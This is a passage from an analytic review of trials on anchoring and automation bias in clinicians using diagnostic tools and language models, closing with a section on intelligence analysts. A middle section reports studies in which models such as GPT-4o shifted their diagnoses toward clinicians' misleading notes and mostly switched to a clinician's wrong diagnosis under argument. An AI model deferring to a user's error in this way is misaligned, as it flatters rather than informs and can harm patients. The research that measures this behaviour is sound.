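Doctors with real patients seem to have neglected fewer of Isabel's suggestions. If its suggestions account for all 13 of the unsafe work-ups that became safe, and doctors ignored a useful suggestion in five others, they acted on 13 of 18, or 72%. The numbers are small, and these doctors used Isabel because they were unsure about a sick child, whom they could examine again, which could explain some of the improvements. But the list was unranked in both studies, so its order cannot explain why uptake was so much higher in one of them.

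Participants who used the ranked lists of ILIAD and QMR added missed diagnoses at almost the same rate as Isabel's users did in the simulated cases. This does not show that ranking makes no difference, because ILIAD's list often lacked the correct diagnosis, so its users probably had fewer correct suggestions to take up. The diseases and the time available also differed.

None of these trials showed clinicians the same list in different orders. In the 2003 study, the position of the correct diagnosis depended partly on what the residents entered. In the Japanese trial, its position changed only from one vignette to another, when the disease changed too.

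An experiment on order alone would need a fairly large sample to find a modest effect. Suppose Berner and colleagues had randomly put the correct diagnosis near the top of QMR's list in half of their 272 cases and near the bottom in the rest. If about half of the residents' final lists included that diagnosis, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 17 percentage points between the two positions. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 800 cases, more than the 604 readings in the Google trial. Both calculations treat every reading as independent, but each resident gave four answers and the cases covered only four diseases, so the researchers would have needed more.

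## Is the stronger anchor the tool's suggestion or the clinician's own first idea?

A clinician usually has a diagnosis in mind before she consults a decision-support tool, and she may anchor on that instead of the tool's suggestion. In their 2003 study of QMR, Berner and colleagues concluded that residents anchored strongly on the diagnoses they had listed before using the program. A doctor who does this is more likely to ignore the tool when it is right than to follow it too readily.

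If the tool's list is the stronger anchor, clinicians should follow it even after they have committed to a diagnosis, so a late list should change about as many answers as an early one. If their own first idea is stronger, a late list should change few answers, and a list shown before they have formed an idea should change more.

An advantage from seeing the list early would not show that clinicians use it sensibly. A doctor who sees it before forming her own idea may simply anchor on it, which helps her if the list is good and harms her if it is bad. Some resistance to a late list is also reasonable, because a doctor who has questioned and examined a patient knows things that a list based on age and chest pain leaves out.

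Experiments that showed advice only after clinicians had answered suggest that a first answer is hard to change. Dreiseitl and Binder's dermatologists kept their diagnosis in about three-quarters of the cases where the tool disagreed. In Goddard's experiment, the doctor's own answer was the stronger anchor. When doctors and the advice disagreed and one of them was right, the doctors kept their prescription an estimated 63% of the time, although the advice was right about 70% of the time. Unless they could tell good advice from bad, they would have done better to follow it every time.

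### GPs who saw the list before asking any questions

The 2015 trial *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* directly tested the timing of suggestions. The researchers gave nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness to 297 GPs in England, including 30 trainees. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, ovarian cancer could look like irritable bowel syndrome, and a clot in the lung could look like a chest infection. The GPs asked for whatever information they wanted, and a researcher on the phone selected the answers that appeared on their screens.

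One group of GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses right after reading a short description of the patient and the reason for the visit. The researchers had made the lists by entering the same information into DXplain. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one. The GPs had to keep the list on screen for at least 20 seconds before they could ask their first question. A second group gave a diagnosis and a management plan before seeing any suggestions. They then saw the diagnoses that their own questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answers. The control group saw no list.

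GPs diagnosed 63% of the patients correctly without a list, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list as with no list (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. For the late list, the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), so the trial did not detect a benefit.

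This does not establish that the early list was better than the late one. The two confidence intervals overlap for much of their length, and the researchers compared each group with the control group but not with each other. A rough calculation from their figures puts the odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.19 times as high with the early list as with the late one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.95 to 1.5. (The researchers also report an odds ratio of 1.91 for the early list, but from a model in which the effect could vary with the difficulty of the case. That figure probably describes the easy cases rather than all nine.)

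Neither list corrected many mistakes. If all three groups would have been equally accurate unaided, the early list removed about 6 of every 37 errors and the late list about 2, although the correct diagnosis was always on the early list. GPs who followed the tool uncritically could hardly have gained much more, because a list of 17 diagnoses gives no indication of which one to follow. The researchers randomised the order of the diagnoses for each GP because they were concerned that GPs would ignore those near the bottom. The trial therefore compares the GP's own idea with a whole list that has no leading suggestion, which limits what it can show about the effect of a tool's first suggestion.

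The late list's weaker result fits the idea that GPs cling to their first diagnosis, but a more mundane explanation is that revising it took extra work. When the list appeared, they had already finished the consultation and chosen a treatment or referral, so testing a new possibility meant reopening the case and asking more questions. The program recorded both their preliminary and final diagnoses, so the researchers could count how many GPs changed their diagnosis and in which direction, but the published comparison uses only overall accuracy.

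Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues later built the early list into a commercial patient-record system and tested it with actors playing patients (*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, 2017). Thirty-four London GPs saw six patients with their usual software and, on a later day, six different patients with the list. Their working diagnosis was correct in 49.5% of consultations without the list and 58.3% with it (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77).

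This list began with common diseases (more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people a year), followed by uncommon ones (10 to 50) and rare ones (fewer than 10), in random order within each band. As the GP entered symptoms and signs, the program reordered the diagnoses based on both these rates and the findings so far. No group in the trial saw the list late or in another order, so the trial shows only that GPs did better in the session with an early, ordered list.

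Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the session with the list always came second. Kostopoulou and colleagues checked whether GPs improved from one patient to the next within each session and found no statistically significant trend, but in the session without the list, the estimated odds of a correct diagnosis rose by about 10% with each patient. If that trend were real and continued, it would multiply the odds by about 1.8 over six patients, which is more than the difference between the sessions.

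An early list may also strengthen an idea the physician already has. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes an experiment in which some physicians saw a list that included the most likely diagnosis and others saw a list without it. Physicians whose list omitted it changed their initial diagnosis more often. The researchers suggest that physicians who see their own leading diagnosis on a list may feel more certain of it and stop considering others. Alternatively, physicians whose diagnosis is missing from the list may take that as evidence against it. The experiment can't settle which happened, because neither group differed detectably from physicians who saw no list.

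### Isabel before and after the full case

Late suggestions did better than early ones in a Canadian study. For *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues recruited 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians in 2020. They used the eight easiest and eight hardest of the 36 cases from the 1990s trial of ILIAD and QMR.

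Everyone started by writing a differential diagnosis from the patient's basic details and main complaint, such as a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing. One group then used Isabel, revised their list, read the rest of the case and revised the list again. The other group read the rest of the case and revised their list before using Isabel.

| | Early Isabel | Late Isabel |
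|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the initial list | 12% | 11% |
| After the next step | 19% (Isabel) | 21% (rest of the case) |
| On the final list | 25% (rest of the case) | 30% (Isabel) |

The final difference was 5 percentage points in favour of late use (95% confidence interval 1 to 8). In the paper, Sibbald and colleagues say they expected late use to improve accuracy more. But in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, they predicted the largest improvements with early use. The result therefore contradicts their original prediction.

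Comparing the two groups after they had read the full case gives a better estimate of the benefit of early use than the rise from 12% to 19%. At that stage, the early group had the correct diagnosis on 25% of their lists, and the late group, which had not yet used Isabel, had it on 21%. Early use therefore probably added about 4 percentage points. Late use seems to have added 9, but part of that gain may come from thinking again, because no group reconsidered the full case without Isabel. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are upper limits for this reason. If a second look alone would have added 5 points, early and late use were equally helpful.

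Late users could also give Isabel details from the whole case, whereas early users had only the main complaint to enter. The early list in the GP trial came from similarly sparse information, but it was guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis, unlike Isabel's early lists. Late users also spent more than twice as long with Isabel, at 189 seconds per case compared with 89.

Another difference is that everyone in the Canadian experiment formed their own ideas before seeing the tool's suggestions. Even the early group had already written down an average of five or six diagnoses. The experiment compares using Isabel early, with little information, to using it later, with a lot, so it can't show whether having a first idea makes doctors less receptive to suggestions.

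The early users' lists grew by 2.3 diagnoses on average when they used Isabel, then shrank by 0.9 when they read the full case, while the share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose. The users were evidently willing to discard diagnoses that the facts did not support, but the averages don't show whether the discarded ones were Isabel's or their own.

### A language model's opinion, first or second

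Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, repeated the comparison with a language model. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they enrolled 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to work on up to six vignettes in an hour. The tool was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. It gave five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, so this trial had a first suggestion, unlike the GP trial.

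In one group, 27 doctors could use the model from the start of each case. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional references, then pasted those answers and the vignette into the model and could revise what they had written. In both groups, the model could show a table of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's answers first and 82% when they wrote their own first. The difference of 3.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10. The 75% baseline was the second group's average before seeing the model's answers. As in the Canadian experiment, that group's improvement therefore includes any benefit from thinking again.

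These scores are on a 19-point scale that covered the diagnoses a doctor considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors did 8.9 points better when the model's advice came first (1.1 to 16). This result bears more directly on anchoring, because a doctor who accepts the model's advice has to revise these decisions. But it is one of several secondary comparisons, and the interval is probably too narrow because the researchers' method treated each case as independent, although each doctor completed about four.

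Doctors who had already committed to an answer often still changed it after seeing the model's. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases. In another 61 cases they already had full marks, so scores rose in roughly 60% of the about 85 cases with room for improvement. Scores fell in 12 cases, which shows that late advice can also make an answer worse.

| | GPs with DXplain's suggestions | Clinicians with Isabel | Doctors with GPT-4 |
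|---|---|---|---|
| Did clinicians write down their own ideas before the early suggestions? | No | Yes | No |
| What the result measures | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | Score out of 19, as a percentage |
| Early suggestions | 69% | 25% | 85% |
| Late suggestions | 65% | 30% | 82% |
| Without suggestions | 63% | 21% | 75% |

The results of the GP trial and the GPT-4 trial both lean towards early suggestions, but neither shows a clear overall difference. Only the Isabel experiment found a statistically significant overall difference, and it favours late use. This may be because Isabel's users could add a suggestion without giving anything up, whereas a GP who accepted a late suggestion had to abandon the diagnosis she had just submitted. Sibbald and colleagues also think this difference may explain why their result differs. If so, a first idea could stop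 clinicians from changing their minds but not from adding diagnoses to their lists.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The Canadian researchers also scored the lists with a method that accounted for the correct diagnosis's rank, and they report reaching the same conclusions. If participants had only added Isabel's suggestions to the end of an unchanged list, late use should have looked less beneficial under that method. The difference in the quality of the tool's information seems at least as likely to explain the result.

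None of the three studies deliberately varied whether the suggestions were right, so they can't distinguish anchoring on early advice from sensible use of it. Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's opinion is more persuasive when it comes before the doctor's own, as an earlier radiology study found. If so, wrong advice should also do more damage when it comes early, and writing down a diagnosis first would partly protect a doctor, though these trials can't show how much.

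### When the clinician's idea changes the list

The two anchors can also reinforce each other, because a clinician's own idea affects what she tells the tool. In the QMR study by Berner and colleagues, residents were more likely to see the correct diagnosis displayed prominently if they already had it in mind. A resident who sees her own suspicion there may take it as confirmation, which helps if she is right but could also encourage her if she is wrong.

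The prototype used with actors made this easy. When a GP clicked on a suggested diagnosis, the program displayed the associated symptoms and signs, and the GP could mark each one as present or absent. Those entries then affected the order of the list. A GP who opened only the disease she suspected would gather findings relevant to that disease and few relevant to the alternatives. However, marking symptoms as absent could also move that disease down the list.

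With QMR, the clinician's idea could affect the ranking only through the findings she entered, whereas a language model can be given the idea itself. In the GPT-4 trial, the researchers instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but they noticed that its "independent" analysis often resembled what the doctor had pasted in. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of 29 cases in which it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% of 29 cases, matched by vignette, in which it had received no doctor's answers.

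When doctors saw the model's opinion second, it repeated some of their own ideas, so they may have had less to learn from it. Their lower scores on the final diagnosis and next steps could result from poorer advice rather than from stubbornness.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect on a larger scale. They took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026 and removed the discussion of the diagnosis. They then tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen, some of them with several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

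- with the vignette alone
- with the vignette and an expert's notes, which listed the correct diagnosis among others and recommended suitable next steps
- with the vignette and misleading notes, which left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take

The models had instructions to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. With the misleading notes, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21. All 21 versions also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often with the expert's notes, and 13 ranked it first significantly less often with the misleading ones.

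The two averages don't fairly measure whether models learn more from good notes than from bad ones. As Lopez and colleagues point out, the expert's notes contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading notes only left out the correct diagnosis, without giving reasons against it or suggesting a particular wrong one. To score lower, a model had to drop a diagnosis it would otherwise have listed, so the 5.4-point fall is stronger evidence of the notes' influence than its size suggests.

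The effect also varied widely between models. With the misleading notes, GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 without reasoning fell from 75.5% to 65.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Longer reasoning reduced the drop for GPT-5 but had no consistent effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

The researchers also simulated a clinician arguing with the model. When the model had chosen the correct diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, GPT-4o switched 97% of the time, while versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched only 6% to 7% of the time. But when those GPT-5 versions had chosen the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, they switched in only 26% to 28% of cases. A model that seldom switches to a clinician's wrong diagnosis may therefore also seldom switch to a correct one.

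The clinicians in these experiments were scripted, but real doctors' notes had a similar effect. When the researchers gave GPT-4o some of the answers doctors had written in the earlier GPT-4 trial, the share of its lists containing at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

The study showed that a clinician's hypothesis changes the model's list, but it did not test what doctors do after a model repeats their ideas. The changed list could plausibly make a clinician more confident, but this has not been measured. She would have difficulty noticing her influence on the list, because the model presents her own diagnosis as the result of a separate analysis.

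A tool's agreement with a clinician deserves much less weight if the tool has already read the clinician's diagnosis. As an invented example, suppose a doctor thinks her diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right. A tool that has not seen it would rank it first 60% of the time if it is right and 15% of the time if it is wrong, so seeing it ranked first should raise her estimate to 80%. A tool that has seen it might rank it first 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong, so the same list should raise her estimate only to 60%.

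A clinician who admits doubt to the tool can get better suggestions. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash again listed the correct diagnoses that misleading notes had caused them to omit, and they still benefited from good notes. But the statement did little or nothing to move the correct diagnosis back to the top of their lists, so it helps less when a doctor reads only the first entry.

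When a model's answers shift readily toward a clinician's views, the researchers recommend asking for its diagnoses before giving it the clinician's own. A doctor can still think first by writing down her diagnoses, giving the model only the case, and comparing the two lists afterwards. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial who answered first lost the benefit of an independent list when they pasted in their answers along with the vignette. Everyone in the trial had the same vignette, but a doctor with a real patient has to write the case description herself. If she does so after settling on a diagnosis, her choice of findings can still influence the model's list.

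## Do experience, trust or confidence protect against it?

In the Japanese trial of AI-generated lists, the least experienced physicians' diagnoses matched the AI's most often. Harada and colleagues compared match rates by seniority and by whether the physicians said they trusted the AI.

| Physicians | Number with and without the list | Matched the AI, with list | Matched the AI, without list | Excess, in points |
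|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 3 and 2 | 107 of 135 (79.3%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 26.8 |
| Residents | 4 and 4 | 123 of 176 (69.9%) | 101 of 185 (54.6%) | 15.3 |
| Attending physicians | 4 and 5 | 114 of 179 (63.7%) | 124 of 220 (56.4%) | 7.3 |
| Trusted the AI | 6 and 7 | 209 of 268 (78.0%) | 171 of 311 (55.0%) | 23.0 |
| Did not trust the AI | 5 and 4 | 135 of 222 (60.8%) | 96 of 174 (55.2%) | 5.6 |

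Without the list, all these groups gave diagnoses that matched it at nearly the same rate, so the interns' diagnoses were not already closer to the AI's. Interns who saw the list also gave fewer diagnoses that were not on it, 0.6 per vignette compared with 1.2 for interns who did not see it. For attending physicians, who had finished their specialist training, the figures were 1.0 and 1.2.

These large differences depend on very few people. Only two interns worked without the list. If one of them had matched the AI eight more times over her 16 vignettes, the excess for interns would have fallen from 27 points to 17. The researchers also divided the physicians by sex, and each unplanned comparison among 22 people makes it more likely that they will find a difference by chance. In the main analysis, for example, Harada and colleagues found that men made commission errors in 18.8% of answers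 and women in 7.8%, and sex was a statistically significant predictor after adjustment. But seven men and four women are too few to conclude that male doctors are more easily misled.

The list had a statistically significant effect on interns (P < .001) and not on attending physicians (P = .17), but these two results do not show that the effect differed significantly between the groups. In a direct comparison, the gap between their excesses is 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 36. An interval that accounted for the diagnoses coming from only 14 people would probably be wider and could include zero.

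The trust result has further problems. The physicians answered a single yes-or-no question about both the AI's history-taking and its diagnoses, so anyone who trusted the histories but not the diagnoses could not answer accurately. Harada and colleagues warn that nobody had validated the question. If the physicians answered it after the test, having just followed the AI may have led some to say they trusted it.

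Commission errors followed the same pattern as the matches. Interns made them in 25.0% of answers, residents in 12.5% and attending physicians in 9.4%. The rate was 19.8% for physicians who trusted the AI and 8.8% for those who did not. When the researchers analyzed sex, experience and trust together, only sex and experience were statistically significant. Trust may therefore have mattered partly because less experienced physicians were more trusting. Distrust of machines in particular may not help much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert.

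Differences in when physicians checked the list, as well as in knowledge, may help explain why seniority mattered. Most residents and attending physicians told Harada and colleagues that they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most interns checked it soon after reading the vignette. If that explains part of the difference, interns could get some of the same protection by thinking of their own diagnoses first.

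### How well do experienced readers resist wrong suggestions?

A mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions gives stronger evidence about experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw one suggested category per image, not a ranked list. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

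| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many of the misleading cases correctly as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of them wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. The moderately experienced radiologists did only 5 points better than the inexperienced ones. The top group had only five people, but chance alone is unlikely to explain its lead because accuracy varied fairly little within each group.

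Like the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, this study had no unaided group, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones. Very experienced radiologists may also have been better at reading the 12 mammograms in the first place, which would explain some of their apparent resistance to wrong suggestions.

It was also reasonable to believe the system at first, after it had made ten correct suggestions in a row. Sánchez notes that the later error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

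A smaller experiment on brain scans did measure unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that marked nonexistent bulges on some scans. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, moderately experienced readers in 18 and very experienced readers in 19. With the AI's false marks, the count fell to 7 for inexperienced readers and 14 for moderately experienced readers, and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

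The three groups did about equally well without the tool, so greater skill at reading these scans probably doesn't explain the difference. The very experienced readers seem to have resisted the false marks completely. However, there were only nine readers, or about three per group. A mark on an artery is also easier to check than a list of possible diagnoses, because an expert can look at the marked spot and see a normal branching vessel.

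Expertise also helped when the advice came from language models with written explanations. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest-imaging cases. The suggestions came from GPT-5, which was given radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, and from GPT-4o, which was given only the images and was right in 27%. Greater expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half (odds ratio 0.54), and greater confidence reduced them by a fifth (0.80).

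By contrast, the better the explanation, the less likely readers were to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and the more likely they were to accept a wrong one (1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumor of the lung's lining as a synovial sarcoma, and its description of the scan was convincing enough that four of five readers accepted the error. Readers therefore cannot rely on the quality of an explanation to judge whether the diagnosis is right.

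### Do experts gain less because they resist good advice?

A doctor who resists wrong suggestions might also resist correct ones. A brain MRI experiment by Schramm and colleagues seems at first to support this, because experts gained the least from the tool. It appeared in *Radiology* in 2026 as *Performing Best When Needed Least*. The preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, describes 12 readers, in three groups of four, who worked on 40 complex cases. For each scan, they described the main finding and gave three diagnoses. They then saw three suggestions that GPT-4.1 had based on their own description, and revised their answers.

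| Readers | Correct diagnosis in top three, alone | With GPT-4.1 | Gain, in points | Gain as a share of initial misses | Range for three models using the readers' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 | 34% | 63.2% to 67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 | 36% | 71.8% to 77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 | 26% | 78.8% to 83.8% |

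The neuroradiologists missed the correct diagnosis in only 17% of readings, so they could not have gained 19 points. The gains were much closer as a share of the diagnoses each group had missed, at about a third for both groups of residents and a quarter for the neuroradiologists. The remaining difference could be chance, because the neuroradiologists had only about 27 misses to correct. Those misses were probably also the hardest readings, on which GPT-4.1 was more likely to fail too.

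The neuroradiologists also had less reason to defer to the models. According to accuracy figures that AuntMinnieEurope reports from the published paper, the three models did about as well with the neuroradiologists' descriptions as the neuroradiologists did alone. Neurology and neurosurgery residents gave the models poorer descriptions, but the models were still at least 20 points more accurate than the residents alone. After revising their answers, both groups of residents were about as accurate as the models, so they could have done roughly as well by copying GPT-4.1's three diagnoses.

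The same difference in need appears in *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* (2026), a study of 127 brain tumour cases. Before assistance, board-certified radiologists had the correct diagnosis among their first three in 80.7% of cases and trainees in 62.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.0% and ChatGPT-4o 82.7%, but both models had structured radiology reports that the human readers lacked. Greater need could also explain why students gained more than doctors from ILIAD and QMR in the 1990s trial.

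*LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, an account of Schramm's published paper, reports that some readers rejected correct suggestions from GPT-4.1, while fewer abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. But an expert who gains little from the model's suggestions has not necessarily resisted them. In one case, GPT-4.1 suggested the correct diagnosis from both a neurosurgery resident's description and a neuroradiologist's, and only the resident benefited. The neuroradiologist may have rejected the suggestion or may already have listed the disease. A fair test of resistance would count only the readings in which the reader had missed the diagnosis and the model suggested it.

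### Do physicians know when they need help?

Doctors could avoid much of the risk if they consulted a list only when their own diagnosis was wrong, but they would have to know when that was. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005) reports a study in which Friedman and colleagues asked senior medical students, residents and faculty internists to diagnose difficult cases. After each case, the participants rated on a four-point scale whether they would seek further help. The researchers treated this as a measure of confidence. (The three groups and the overall success rate of 40% match the first lists in the trial of ILIAD and QMR, so the answers probably come from that trial.)

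Confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases for faculty, 63% for residents and 78% for students. Friedman attributes the students' higher figure to the cases being too hard for them, which they knew. If the three groups were equal in size, students were right only about a quarter of the time. A student who asked for help with every case would therefore have matched in about 74% of cases without knowing which diagnoses were wrong. Faculty were right half the time, so the same policy would have given them only 50%, and by that standard they had better insight than students.

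The published percentages imply roughly these results for every 100 faculty cases:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 27 | 13 |
| Wanted help | 23 | 37 |

Faculty were right more often when they felt confident (68% of cases) than when they wanted help (38%). But a faculty member who consulted a list only when she wanted help would leave 13 of her 50 errors unexamined. She would also consult it in 23 cases where she was already right, and might abandon the correct diagnosis. Friedman worries about both problems and concludes that decision-support software should not always wait for a doctor to ask, because doctors who are wrong but confident won't look for help and may not welcome it.

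Whether a list should appear unasked also depends on how good the tool is. In the trial of ILIAD and QMR, participants who consulted the programs dropped about 15% of their correct diagnoses and added about 20% of the ones they had missed. At those rates, consulting the program in the 40 cases where faculty were confident would gain about 3 correct diagnoses and lose 4. In the 60 cases where they wanted help, it would gain about 7 and lose between 3 and 4. So with those programs, faculty would have done slightly better to skip the list when they felt confident, even though they were wrong in a third of those cases.

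A better tool would reverse this result. If doctors using it added 40% of the correct diagnoses they had missed and dropped only 5% of those they had already listed (both rates are invented), consulting it in the confident cases would gain about 5 diagnoses and lose 1. These calculations assume that doctors change their lists equally often whether or not they feel confident. Confident doctors probably make fewer changes of both kinds, which would reduce both the gains and the losses.

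Asking whether someone wants help is also an imperfect way to measure confidence. A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis may sensibly want a second opinion if the alternative is dangerous. Friedman and colleagues would have counted her as underconfident if she was right, so their figures may overstate how often doctors doubt themselves needlessly.

Confidence is even less useful as a safeguard after a doctor has seen the tool's output. In Schramm's experiment, GPT-4.1 raised confidence in every group, most among the neurology and neurosurgery residents. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, their main reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement. Their extra confidence came from the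 AI, so it was not independent evidence that the AI was right.

### Asking physicians to judge the list

Physicians can ask whether to trust the list, rather than whether they need help. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, with 20 physicians in Japan in August and September 2023. Each physician read 20 cases, each with a list of ten diagnoses from AI Monshin, a system that takes patients' histories in the waiting room. They had three minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses. The researchers also asked a randomly chosen half of the physicians whether each list contained the correct diagnosis.

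The question did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points better with the question to 13 points worse, so a small benefit is possible, but not the 15-point improvement that the researchers designed the experiment to detect.

The physicians were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the list contained the correct diagnosis. It did in ten of the 20 cases, so guessing would have been right half the time, and the physicians were right 61.5% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from trusting the list too much. They said it contained the correct diagnosis in 87 of the 100 readings where it did, but also in 64 of the 100 where it did not.

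Physicians diagnosed the patient correctly in 54.5% of readings when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that more accurate judgements of the list could therefore improve diagnosis. But knowing the diagnosis may instead make the list easier to judge, since a physician who recognizes appendicitis can simply check whether it is listed. Asking a physician who has no idea what is wrong to judge the list does not give her the knowledge she needs to do so.

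The question may even have increased physicians' trust in the list. At the end, those who had answered it estimated the list's accuracy at 72.5%, while the others estimated 45%. The true figure was 50%. With ten people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant (P = .12). The other group may also have been judging the lists without being asked, which would make the question look less useful than it is.

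Nobody told the physicians beforehand how accurate the AI was, so they had to judge each list from the case alone. In the next trial, Sakamoto and colleagues plan to tell participants the AI's accuracy and to use a second system that alerts participants when they trust the AI too much or too little. The researchers estimate they need about 158 people for that trial.

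## How far do the findings apply to intelligence analysts?

Intelligence analysts use ranked lists for two different jobs. An analyst who wants to know why a neighbouring state has moved troops to its border might weigh three hypotheses: an exercise, a bluff and an invasion. This resembles differential diagnosis, so the trials with clinicians are a reasonable, if rough, guide to it. They are a much poorer guide for an analyst working through a queue of several thousand suspicious bank transfers.

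Rival hypotheses are different explanations of the same evidence. If exactly one of the three is true, their probabilities add up to 100%, so an analyst who becomes more confident of an exercise must become less confident of the other two combined. The list is also short enough to read in full. After seeing a tool's list, she can still adopt a wrong first entry or drop the right hypothesis, just as a clinician can with a diagnosis.

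An analyst has to choose between leads in a queue only because time is limited. Five of the transfers may belong to five separate crimes, or all of them may be innocent, and the analyst usually learns little about the 200th by clearing the first. A clinician who writes down a wrong first suggestion has made a mistake, but an analyst who opens the first lead and finds it innocent has not. An analyst would be anchoring if they judged a lead more suspicious than its contents warrant because it ranked high, or dismissed one too quickly because it ranked low.

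The best order for a queue sometimes also depends on how serious each lead is, not just how likely. Suppose the top lead has a 40% chance of exposing a minor fraud and the 50th has a 5% chance of exposing a planned bombing. If the analyst considers the bombing 100 times as serious, she should open the 50th lead before the top one. A clinician also has to look out for unlikely but dangerous diseases, though she can usually keep both the likely and the dangerous diagnosis on her list and test for each.

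### Why the medical findings might carry over

Clinicians and analysts are both trained to choose between explanations when the data are incomplete. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, argue that experts in medicine, policing and aviation all work efficiently by attending selectively and drawing on what they expect to see, and that these habits can also make them miss things.

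*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter by Martha Whitesmith, pools earlier experiments on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and serial position effects, which are changes in judgement caused by the order in which evidence arrives. Whitesmith finds no compelling evidence that either affects intelligence analysis differently from other analysis. This gives more support for applying the findings about clinicians' own first ideas to analysts than for applying those about a tool's first suggestion, because the serial position experiments concern the order of evidence rather than the order of hypotheses on a list. She also concludes that the amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably influence serial position effects, and all three can differ between a clinic and an intelligence agency.

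*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI-generated assessments because they sound authoritative. The article does not test this claim, but it is plausible, since readers of chest scans accepted more wrong suggestions from language models when the suggestions came with better explanations.

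### Analysts with rival hypotheses

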